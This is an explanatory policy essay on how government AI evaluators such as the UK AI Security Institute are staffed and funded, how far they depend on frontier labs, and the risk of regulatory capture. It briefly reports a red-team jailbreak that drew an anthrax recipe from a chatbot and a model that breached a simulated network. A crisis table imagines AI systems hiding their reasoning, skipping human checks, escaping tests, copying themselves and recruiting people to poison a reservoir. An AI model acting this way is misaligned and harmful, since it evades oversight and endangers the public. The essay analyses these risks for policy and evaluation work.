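# Expertise in AI developers and the staffing of government evaluators

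## What government evaluators do and what they depend on

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a handful of companies train nearly all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these developers, or labs. Since 2023 governments have set up public bodies to test the companies' models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as acting differently in tests than in use. Britain announced the first of these government evaluators in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have since founded something similar.

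Some people want to go further and make permission to scale up an AI system depend on a public finding that the system is safe enough. But most of the people with the skill to judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and those companies also hold the models and most of the computing hardware. Some want governments to hire enough of these people to make their own judgments. Others doubt that people who come from the labs, and may go back to them, can judge the labs independently. Still others would leave the technical work to private evaluators and have the state license and supervise them. The dispute depends partly on what public evaluators can already do and what they need from industry to do it.

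### Testing, advising and certifying

Evaluators test a model by measuring what it does under known conditions. Some tests measure capability by giving the model a hard task and seeing how far it gets. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters a developer uses to try to make its model refuse harmful requests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute gives such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

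Advising means telling somebody with power what the results imply. The British government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, sent in April 2026, warned companies about AI-assisted cyberattacks and relied on UK AISI's test of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It also estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. None of this obliged Anthropic or the businesses that received the letter to do anything.

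A developer needs a certifier's finding before it may train a model, or before it may release one. The certifier therefore has to say that the model will not do certain things, even in circumstances that the certifier has only partly tried. A tester who gets a model to break into a simulated network has shown that the model can do it, even if the tester tried nothing else. A failed attempt shows much less, since a better prompt or a longer run might have succeeded. UK AISI acknowledged this when it published its latest cyber results on 1 December 2026, saying that they should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

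UK AISI, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the European Union's AI Office are the public bodies closest to being certifiers, though none of them is one today.

| Body | May it test? | May it advise? | May it certify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| CAISSI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and the law lets it ask for access on pain of a fine | Yes | No, though the European Commission can order a model off the market after release |

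### The three institutions

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, assigned it research to inform policymakers and supply technical tools for regulation, but did not make it a regulator. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from its then parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explained that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has dissolved DSIT. His reshuffle moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, Verdict reported in *The fall of DSIT*.

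The move brought UK AISI closer to the Prime Minister but left it without legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. That goodwill looked less certain in September 2026, when Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that both companies might hold back new models. The previous government had shown no interest in giving the institute more power. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary question from October 2025 on whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, a medical regulator, for example, assesses a medical product, but no one is responsible for approving the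 underlying model.

Developers' goodwill has given UK AISI considerable access to models. When Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, The New York Times reported, and it published findings within six days of the announcement. But according to the same article, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

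The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, of whom over 100 are technical, according to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement it published in June 2026. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. Its website also gives a figure of more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees", which fits the technical staff alone.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66m per financial year. The New York Times mentions £360m of government backing, which is about five and a half times as much, so it must be a total over several years.

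CAISSI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had renamed it CAISSI by the end of September 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit that reports directly to the NIST Director and is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its teams, none of which was hiring, work on the security of AI agents, chemical and biological risks, cyber capabilities and the general assessment of American and foreign frontier models. The head of NIST is also the center's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

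Developers bring their models to CAISI voluntarily, as they do to the British center. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's advice. The article also reports that the safety documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and its sister model Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but weak evidence about the Americans' competence, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and findings that a center shares privately would not appear in a published list.

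ABC News reports that the American center is allocated $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15m and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both are right, because the center has a temporary loan on top of the $10m that Congress appropriates. The loan, from a federal fund for improving government technology called the Technology Modernization Fund, provides $10m over two years, or $5m a year. The British budget of £66m is some $88m at the exchange rate in The New York Times, where £360m is about $480m. That is 8.8 times the center's appropriation and 5.9 times its funding with the loan included. The larger ratio is the better guide to the long run, since the loan lasts only two years.

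Larger sums are under discussion in Washington. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would raise the center's funding to $20m, the most that House spending rules allow for now. A broader draft bill, which its sponsors had not introduced when Transformer wrote about it, would authorise $100m, putting the center's funding slightly ahead of its British counterpart's.

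Transformer's only staffing figure for CAISI is a comparison: UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI therefore had fewer than 67 people if the comparison uses the British total of 200, or fewer than 34 if it uses the more widely quoted figure of 100. Either way, a few dozen people do this work for the US government, although most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US. CAISI has since lost staff.

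The EU AI Office differs from other government evaluators because its powers are set out in law. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy, and the EU AI Act then put it in charge of supervising general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and may request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual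 turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has anything like these powers, but they do not make the Office a certifier. A developer does not need the Office's approval before training a large model or putting one on sale, and the Office does not examine each model before release.

It is also unclear how many people the Office has for technical work. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy officers and administrators as well as technology specialists, and it covers the promotion of AI in Europe as well as the supervision of developers. The main task of one unit, AI Safety, is to evaluate the most capable models. The British figure of 100 counts only technical staff, so the two totals are not comparable, and the testing team in Brussels is almost certainly much smaller than the British one.

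### What one test takes

An evaluation needs people who can design the test and interpret the result, computing power (compute) to run it, and access to the model. UK AISI's hardest cyber test so far combined all three.

The test, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal. UK AISI's staff spent five months designing it, building it and making it secure enough to use, The Jakarta Post reported. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that normally stop such a model from helping with attacks, because the aim was to measure what the model could do. It got through the whole network on its first attempt, without human help. That took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish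 news report. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also completed the test.

UK AISI concluded that the models had carried out original and experimental security research on their own, which it had not seen a model do before. It gave the findings to the Prime Minister before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used them to advise organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to disconnect any system that does not need the internet.

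No human team was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show how the models would fare against a company that fights back. It is more informative about evaluators. The successful run cost about as much as a restaurant meal, but the preparation took five months of skilled work. UK AISI had planned to use the test for several months. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the press that the institute had expected the series to last far longer, and his staff now need a harder test. Buying more compute would not solve this, because they ran short of expert time.

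Money also could not buy access to a company's closed models. If OpenAI had declined to take part before release, UK AISI would have had an elaborate simulated network but no pre-release model to test in it. Evaluators can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download them, but the strongest models come from companies that do not release their weights.

### Who has the people and the compute

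Developers control access to their own models by definition. They control only part of the supply of AI experts and compute, but their share has grown over two decades.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) traced the earlier part of this history in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science*. About 21% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2004, and close to 70% did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, by which time the average industrial model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5bn on AI research, while companies worldwide spent more than $340bn on AI.

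Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, provides later figures. Its 2025 edition attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, and its 2026 edition put the share for 2025 above 90%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 96%, because "notable" models are a wider class than the largest ones. According to the 2024 edition, about 71% of the AI PhD graduates of 2022 in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 20% stayed in universities, while less than a tenth went into government and all other destinations combined. The PhD figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they exclude the many engineers without doctorates. Still, they describe the pool from which UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office have to recruit, at salaries well below what the labs pay.

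Computing power has also shifted towards companies. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled a dataset of large AI machines and found that companies' share of the total computing performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities had most of the rest. The AI Security Institute, which has a budget of £66m, has priority access to British public machines in a programme worth over £1.5bn, but that sum is the value of a national programme that also serves other researchers.

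The imbalance hurts evaluators less than the percentages suggest, at least for compute. UK AISI does not have to train a frontier model in order to test one, and the Zero Energy run would have fitted within any evaluator's budget. Compute becomes a constraint when an evaluator wants to repeat a test thousands of times, or to retrain a model and see whether its good behaviour survives. For people, too, the absolute number matters more than the share. Britain has shown that a public body that needs 100 specialists can find them even if the labs employ nearly everyone else.

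A letter from UK AISI's directors, which the government published on 30 November 2026, complicates this picture. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised its figures. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's list prices, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay in September, excluding shares. At Anthropic, Claude models did the main part of the work in 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

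If these figures are even roughly right, headcounts have become a poor way to compare how much expert work a lab and its evaluator can do. A researcher at OpenAI has a team of agents, which run on compute that OpenAI controls. UK AISI could give its own staff agents too, but it would have to pay for them out of its £66m, and the companies it evaluates sell the best ones. So compute, which hardly mattered in the Zero Energy test, may limit how much expert work an evaluator can do.

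Evaluators also depend on developers for data. OpenAI and Anthropic shared these figures with UK AISI, which did not measure them itself. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledges in the letter that much of its statistical evidence rests on developers' internal estimates. For now, a government that wants to know how fast a lab is automating its own research has to ask the lab. The institute also acknowledges that shortages of compute and training data could slow progress, and that nobody knows when or how far it will speed up.

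According to the letter, the institute may also be missing models that labs use in-house. Labs increasingly use their strongest models this way for months before a public release, and may never release some of them, so governments can learn late what the models can do. An evaluator that starts work shortly before release sees a model near the end of this period, but a certifier with a say over training would have to be involved from the beginning.

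The directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This matters for any public certificate of safety, because a certifier would use the same techniques. More staff and better access would let UK AISI apply today's methods more thoroughly, but would not by themselves make those methods good enough to support a promise about the safety of the next generation of models.

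The government's response gives UK AISI a larger role but no authority over developers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. It also offers the institute's help to other countries, and to developers for the independent evaluation of their models. The voluntary draft standards will cover risk management, the monitoring of advanced models and openness about automated research. A certifier would need standards like these to certify developers against. At present each developer decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and the letter says that outsiders often have no way to check whether it keeps to its own limits.

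## The case for building expertise inside government

Rishi Sunak set out the case for UK AISI at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models first. He argued that governments should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework". He repeated the complaint a week later when he closed the Bletchley Park summit, and added, "That must change", as City AM reported in *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*.

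That is a reason for someone other than the developer to evaluate its models, but a university or an auditing firm could do this instead of the state. Sunak therefore added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

National security is a strong reason to build expertise inside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, illustrates this with a company whose model works out from public data where American intelligence satellites have gaps in their coverage. The company's testers do not realise that the answer is classified, and they release the model. More skill with AI would not help them, because they have no way of knowing which facts are secret.

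Still, secrecy does not strictly require civil servants, because governments also clear outsiders to handle secrets. US government-sponsored research centres such as MITRE and RAND have a much higher proportion of cleared staff than private companies. Public accountability is harder to contract out. From the start, ministers answered to Parliament for the team that became UK AISI, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it does any department's.

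Sunak also presented in-house expertise as an alternative to early regulation. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". That is a good reason to hire experts before legislating, but a weaker one for leaving them without legal powers three years later, when they understand the models much better.

### A start-up inside government

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that began work in summer 2023. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. They gave it similar freedom to act, an initial £100m and a chair who reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, called it "a start-up inside government" in the Frontier AI Taskforce's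 first progress report (2023).

When Hogarth arrived, the department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had recently said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress.

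Within 11 weeks, Hogarth's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years. Years of experience are a crude measure, since fifty people with one year each would score the same as five people with ten. But the government answered Schmidt fairly well by going from one researcher to testing models before their release in almost eight months, by which time the team had become the AI Safety Institute.

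The start-up label referred to several departures from normal civil-service practice. Technical staff came from outside the civil service, and some kept their old posts. The first research director, for example, remained an associate professor at Oxford. An experienced official from Downing Street ran the organisation. The Taskforce aimed to give its researchers the resources they would have had at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024, partly to hire more people. It also tried to work quickly, because it believed government could keep pace only if it could "ship fast and iterate", which means publishing early work and then improving it.

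The advisory board brought in secret knowledge. Its members included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI. The start-up's staff had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and, when they left, the usual rules on the jobs that former officials may take.

Developers welcomed the institute. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described government capacity to measure AI models as critical to managing their risks. Brad Smith of Microsoft applauded the creation of an institute with "its own testing capacity". So the companies accepted that they should not be the only judges of their models. They risked little by praising the institute, though, because it could not make them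 do anything.

### Tours of duty

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued to the House science committee for shorter stints in government. He said people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, so CAISI needed the resources to "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who was questioning him, saw new evidence of urgency in OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI company.

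Someone who would never accept a government salary for a whole career may accept one for a two-year tour of duty. Fixed terms also suit a field in which knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a lab three years ago knows how labs trained models then, while one who left last month knows about the models that an evaluator is about to receive.

But temporary staff are poorly suited to some jobs. Officials and outside experts told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that very few people combine deep knowledge of AI with deep knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. Specialists in different fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common technical language. People on short appointments also struggle to manage projects or lead teams in an unfamiliar bureaucracy. A center that relied on tours of duty would still need permanent staff for these jobs.

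Kratsios's wish for a better-resourced center has support outside the administration. The House science committee unanimously advanced Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in City Journal, which is published by a free-market think tank, found that the center had the right focus but needed more capacity. In October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for an immediate effort to rebuild the government's expertise.

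### Experts on call

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is about emergencies too large for the government's permanent staff to handle. It describes seven that could plausibly happen within two to five years, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Crisis | What AI specialists would do |
|---|---|
| A company's model infers secret details of US satellite coverage | Establish what leaked, and check whether other models can do the same |
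| A military warning system raises unfounded alerts, skips the required human checks and hides its reasoning | Find the cause and restore human oversight |
| A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure | Find the trigger, check other systems for it and design a manual override |
| An American cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet | Recognise the copies by their behaviour and help cut off their computing power and money |
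| Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills | Assess the danger and help labs protect other models |
| An attacker uses a jailbroken commercial model to create and release a new pathogen | Trace how the model helped and strengthen its safeguards |
| A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to recruit people to put it in a reservoir | Shut the agent down and look for others like it |

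The attack on Hugging Face came less than a year later. It had something in common with the espionage agent's escape, although the model belonged to a company.

The authors would call on eight kinds of specialist:

- researchers who study how to understand and control models
- evaluators and red-teamers, who probe models for weaknesses
- experts on how several AI agents interact
- engineers who can monitor hardware and shut systems down
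- defenders against attacks on models and theft of their weights
- security staff for the applications built on models
- forensic analysts who trace contaminated data
- governance specialists who check security controls against official standards

Evaluators are on the list for all seven crises. CAISI employs them, but it had only slightly more than 20 staff when the paper was written.

They doubt that the government could keep hundreds of these specialists permanently at competitive pay. They expect the cost to be prohibitive, and existing pay ceilings would probably prevent it in any case. Permanent staff would also lose touch with frontier work, and the government might find that it had hired for the wrong threat. The pay ceilings are a more serious obstacle than the cost. Even at $1m each, 300 specialists would cost $300m a year, which is thirty times CAISI's appropriation but not much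 for a government that took these scenarios seriously. The argument also does not count against a standing evaluator of UK AISI's size, and they themselves think permanent capacity is important.

For the rest, they identify three existing ways to bring in outsiders. One is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres lend staff to an agency for two years, with one possible extension. The lender may keep paying them. Companies cannot take part, which excludes most people at the leading labs. A lender can also recall its expert at any time, and would most want to do so during a crisis.

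Company employees can receive expert and consultant appointments, but appointees may not do work that an agency's regular staff already do. They can waive their government pay and keep their company salary. In principle, a lab could therefore pay someone who was investigating AI systems for the government, although federal conflict-of-interest rules would still apply.

Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, allows a broader range of work. Appointments under its provision for critical needs last only 30 days, renewable once, and the government must pay the whole salary.

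All three routes commonly take months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, and only US citizens can get one. The paper's most ambitious proposal is therefore a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members in advance, train them together and call them up when needed, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The paper suggests that, of its six recommendations, only this one might be enough by itself.

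Agencies could also hire contractors, but federal guidance requires an agency to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate a contractor's work and formulate alternatives. A government that gets most of its experts from outside still needs some on staff who can tell whether the contractors are right.

### Why hire people who have built the systems

The argument so far supports hiring good technical people from anywhere. The further claim is that evaluators should recruit from the labs. People who have trained frontier models have seen which checks a team skips before a launch and which awkward results it leaves out of a report, so they know where to look for problems and what to ask for.

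Experts inside government can also tell a weak test from a strong one. When a developer reports that its model failed at a dangerous task, an engineer who has spent months getting such models to perform as well as they can is able to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.

Finally, evaluators without legal powers have to persuade a developer's engineers that a flaw is real and worth a delay, and engineers are more likely to listen to someone who has done their job.

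The point about tests is the most convincing, but it does not quite show that the experts must come from developers. The Taskforce's early recruits included people from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Taskforce also worked with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already assessed OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The experts seem to need close experience of frontier models, and people can get some of that outside the labs. An engineer who can reproduce a jailbreak also does not need to trust the person who found it. Personal credibility matters more when the finding is a judgment, for example that a safeguard is too fragile to rely on.

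Caputo (2025) argues more narrowly, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that regulators need sophisticated tests of their own to audit AI companies. These tests must cover every step from a model's capabilities to the harm it might cause. Caputo's argument does not require government to match the labs. Caputo expects that much of the leading evaluation work "will always happen within leading companies" as they try to understand what they are building.

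Caputo argues that the size of a training run may become a poor guide to danger, because developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers. The EU AI Act's compute threshold may not capture this. If more companies reach the frontier this way, regulators will have more models to examine and will need cheap, automated tests. Caputo also warns that a government able to monitor AI closely could abuse that power and violate people's rights. Sunak's appeal to the legitimacy of nation states does not address that risk.

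### What the argument assumes

The case for in-house expertise assumes that enough experts will come. Britain's experience is encouraging. Hogarth believed that his recruits came for the chance to change how society deals with AI risk, at a time when companies were offering people like them large sums. The American evidence is less encouraging. Several people interviewed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described trouble with recruitment and retention. Some of this trouble has little to do with pay. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a good candidate, and standard filters can reject a skilled researcher who has only a bachelor's degree.

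The case for in-house expertise also assumes that developers will give government experts access. Sunak's confidence rested partly on the companies having "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Skilled staff may help an evaluator keep that trust, but they cannot replace the access if a company withdraws it.

The hardest assumption to defend is that former insiders will judge freely. Evaluators want them for their knowledge of the labs and their standing with the people who work there, but the same ties may make them reluctant to find fault. *Building AI Surge Capacity* acknowledges that experts who expect to return to an employer may favour it. Many also own shares or options in AI companies, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks of public service. The paper's partial answer is that a short appointment gives people fewer opportunities to act on a conflict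 of interest. That helps much less with an evaluator on a two-year tour of duty than with a reservist who serves for a fortnight, because the evaluator may test several models from the company that hires them next.

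## The case that reliance on insiders weakens independent judgement

Economists worried about regulators who serve the industry they oversee long before governments tested AI models. In the classic text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves. For example, it can keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The state can also hold back a rival product. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but let them carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

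Stigler claimed too much when he called this the rule. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his article. Moss and Carpenter, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 collection of newer studies, conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so an agency may be strict about some things and lax about others.

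Stigler was mainly interested in industries and politicians. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the later research, including models of what happens inside an agency. One kind of model has three tiers: a legislature or minister who wants to know something about a company, a regulator who can find it out, and the company itself. In a standard version, the regulator can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. If silence is worth $10m to the company, it can offer the regulator up to $10m, in money or in kind. The minister then has to make reporting worth more than $10m to the regulator.

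The model fits AI evaluation well, because a minister cannot easily tell whether evaluators who found nothing stopped looking too early. Companies may also be able to offer large rewards for approval. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, warns that if being first to market is valuable enough, these rewards may outweigh any incentive a government could provide.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A lenient finding is therefore not enough to show capture. A team that misses a danger because it ran out of time has failed, but industry has not captured it. It is also not capture when companies persuade a government to adopt a good policy. UK AISI and its American counterpart do not make rules, so the outcome to worry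 about there is a finding that makes a model look safer than it is.

### Where AI policy experts see industry influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, to academics and researchers, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. Wei, who ran the interviews, showed each expert a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

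| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems, measurements and remedies policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, attend hearings and meet policymakers privately |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release it selectively |
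| Status | 7 | Policymakers favour the views of people they look up to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and news coverage |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Stigler had worried about rules that protect established companies, but most of these experts worried more about weak rules or none. Two thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one when there were rules to enforce. One compared AI with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, because few credible experts have no ties to the companies and no wish to work for them later.

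The sample was small and not random, the questions were about policy in general, and UK AISI was only a few months old at the time. The counts are therefore a guide to where experts saw influence in 2024, but they are poor evidence of how often it distorts safety tests. Dependence on insiders could distort those tests through money, a shared outlook, control of information and fear of losing access.

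### Money and future jobs

An evaluator who owns $2m of shares in a developer loses $100,000 if a bad finding lowers the company's value by 5%. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Evaluators can see which of their former colleagues the company hired, so they have this reason even if the company offers them nothing.

Suppose an evaluator's team has attacked a model's safeguards for three weeks and found only a partial jailbreak. She can ask for two more weeks, or she can write that the attacks had limited success. Either choice is defensible, so her interest in the company could determine which she chooses without her writing anything false.

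One lenient report would prove very little about bias. An observer would have to compare many findings to see whether evaluators were more lenient with companies in which they held shares, or which later hired them, than with other companies that took the same tests. The observer should also look for undue harshness, since a shareholder in one lab may gain when a rival has to delay a launch.

The usual remedies are to make staff sell their shares, keep them off cases in which they have an interest, and impose a cooling-off period before they can join a company they tested. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics rules and training for the officials who apply them. One interviewee said government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices often do not know what jobs at a technology company involve. Recusal is also awkward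 in a field with so few companies, because a small evaluator that hired its best people from three labs could not use some of them whenever it tested a model from one of those labs.

Hopes of a job may not always make evaluators lenient. Some economists argue that the prospect of private employment gives regulators a reason to demonstrate their skill. A lab may well prefer to hire an evaluator who found flaws in its model over one who missed them.

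### A shared outlook

James Kwak, an American law professor, proposed the idea of "cultural capture", which does not depend on self-interest, to help explain why American regulators had been so accommodating to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, described it as having the same results as ordinary capture without any actual corruption. In his account, regulators are more likely to accept a position if it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people they know socially, or people of higher status.

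In AI, an evaluator might hire its staff from labs where testers normally spent a week attacking a new model before launch. The staff might then give the next model a week and sincerely believe they had been thorough. Someone with a career in aviation safety might ask why a week is enough, but nobody on the team would have that background.

The interviews by Wei and colleagues give this worry some support. In seven of them, experts were concerned about the influence of status. One expert said that company executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and promote the views of "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. This is uncomfortably close to the argument for recruiting evaluators from the labs. People who have built these systems may know best where to look for faults, but that does not make them the best judges of how much danger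 the public should accept.

However, no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. This is only weakly reassuring, because there were hardly any AI regulators in early 2024.

If a shared outlook were distorting findings, the evaluator's tests would tend to miss the same things as the developer's. Its staff would also take the same argument more seriously from a well-known lab researcher than from a stranger. An evaluator could check for this by removing the names from some of its results and giving them to reviewers who have never worked at a lab. Kwak's main remedy was to recruit people from varied backgrounds. Many of the experts Wei interviewed thought measures against this kind of capture were unlikely to work. Disclosure rules are not much use against it, because people cannot declare assumptions they do not know they have.

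### Control of information

In 2010 Wendy Wagner, another American law professor, described "information capture", in which an agency receives more technical material than it has time to read. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), she argues that well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical material they submit.

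Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

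This counts against the idea that companies flood the public record, but government evaluators get much of their information in private. Universities can't correct a confidential briefing they haven't seen, as they could a company's public comment. Withholding information is probably a greater danger here than flooding. Experts mentioned withholding or selective release in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while only one expert discussed flooding.

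UK AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, with its company-supplied figures on automated research, shows how this could happen without anyone lying. A lab that measures its progress in ten ways could share the three it is happy for the government to know about, and all three could be accurate. A developer can also influence a test by choosing which version of a model to supply, or by persuading the evaluator to use the developer's own measure of danger. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, when the military knows far more of them and can always produce new ones.

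The signs of weakened judgement would be reports that rely on numbers the evaluator could not reproduce, and conclusions that change when a leak or an accident reveals something the developer already knew. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting and monitoring requirements so that governments can verify what industry tells them, but these work only if somebody on the government's side knows what to ask for.

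### Fear of losing access

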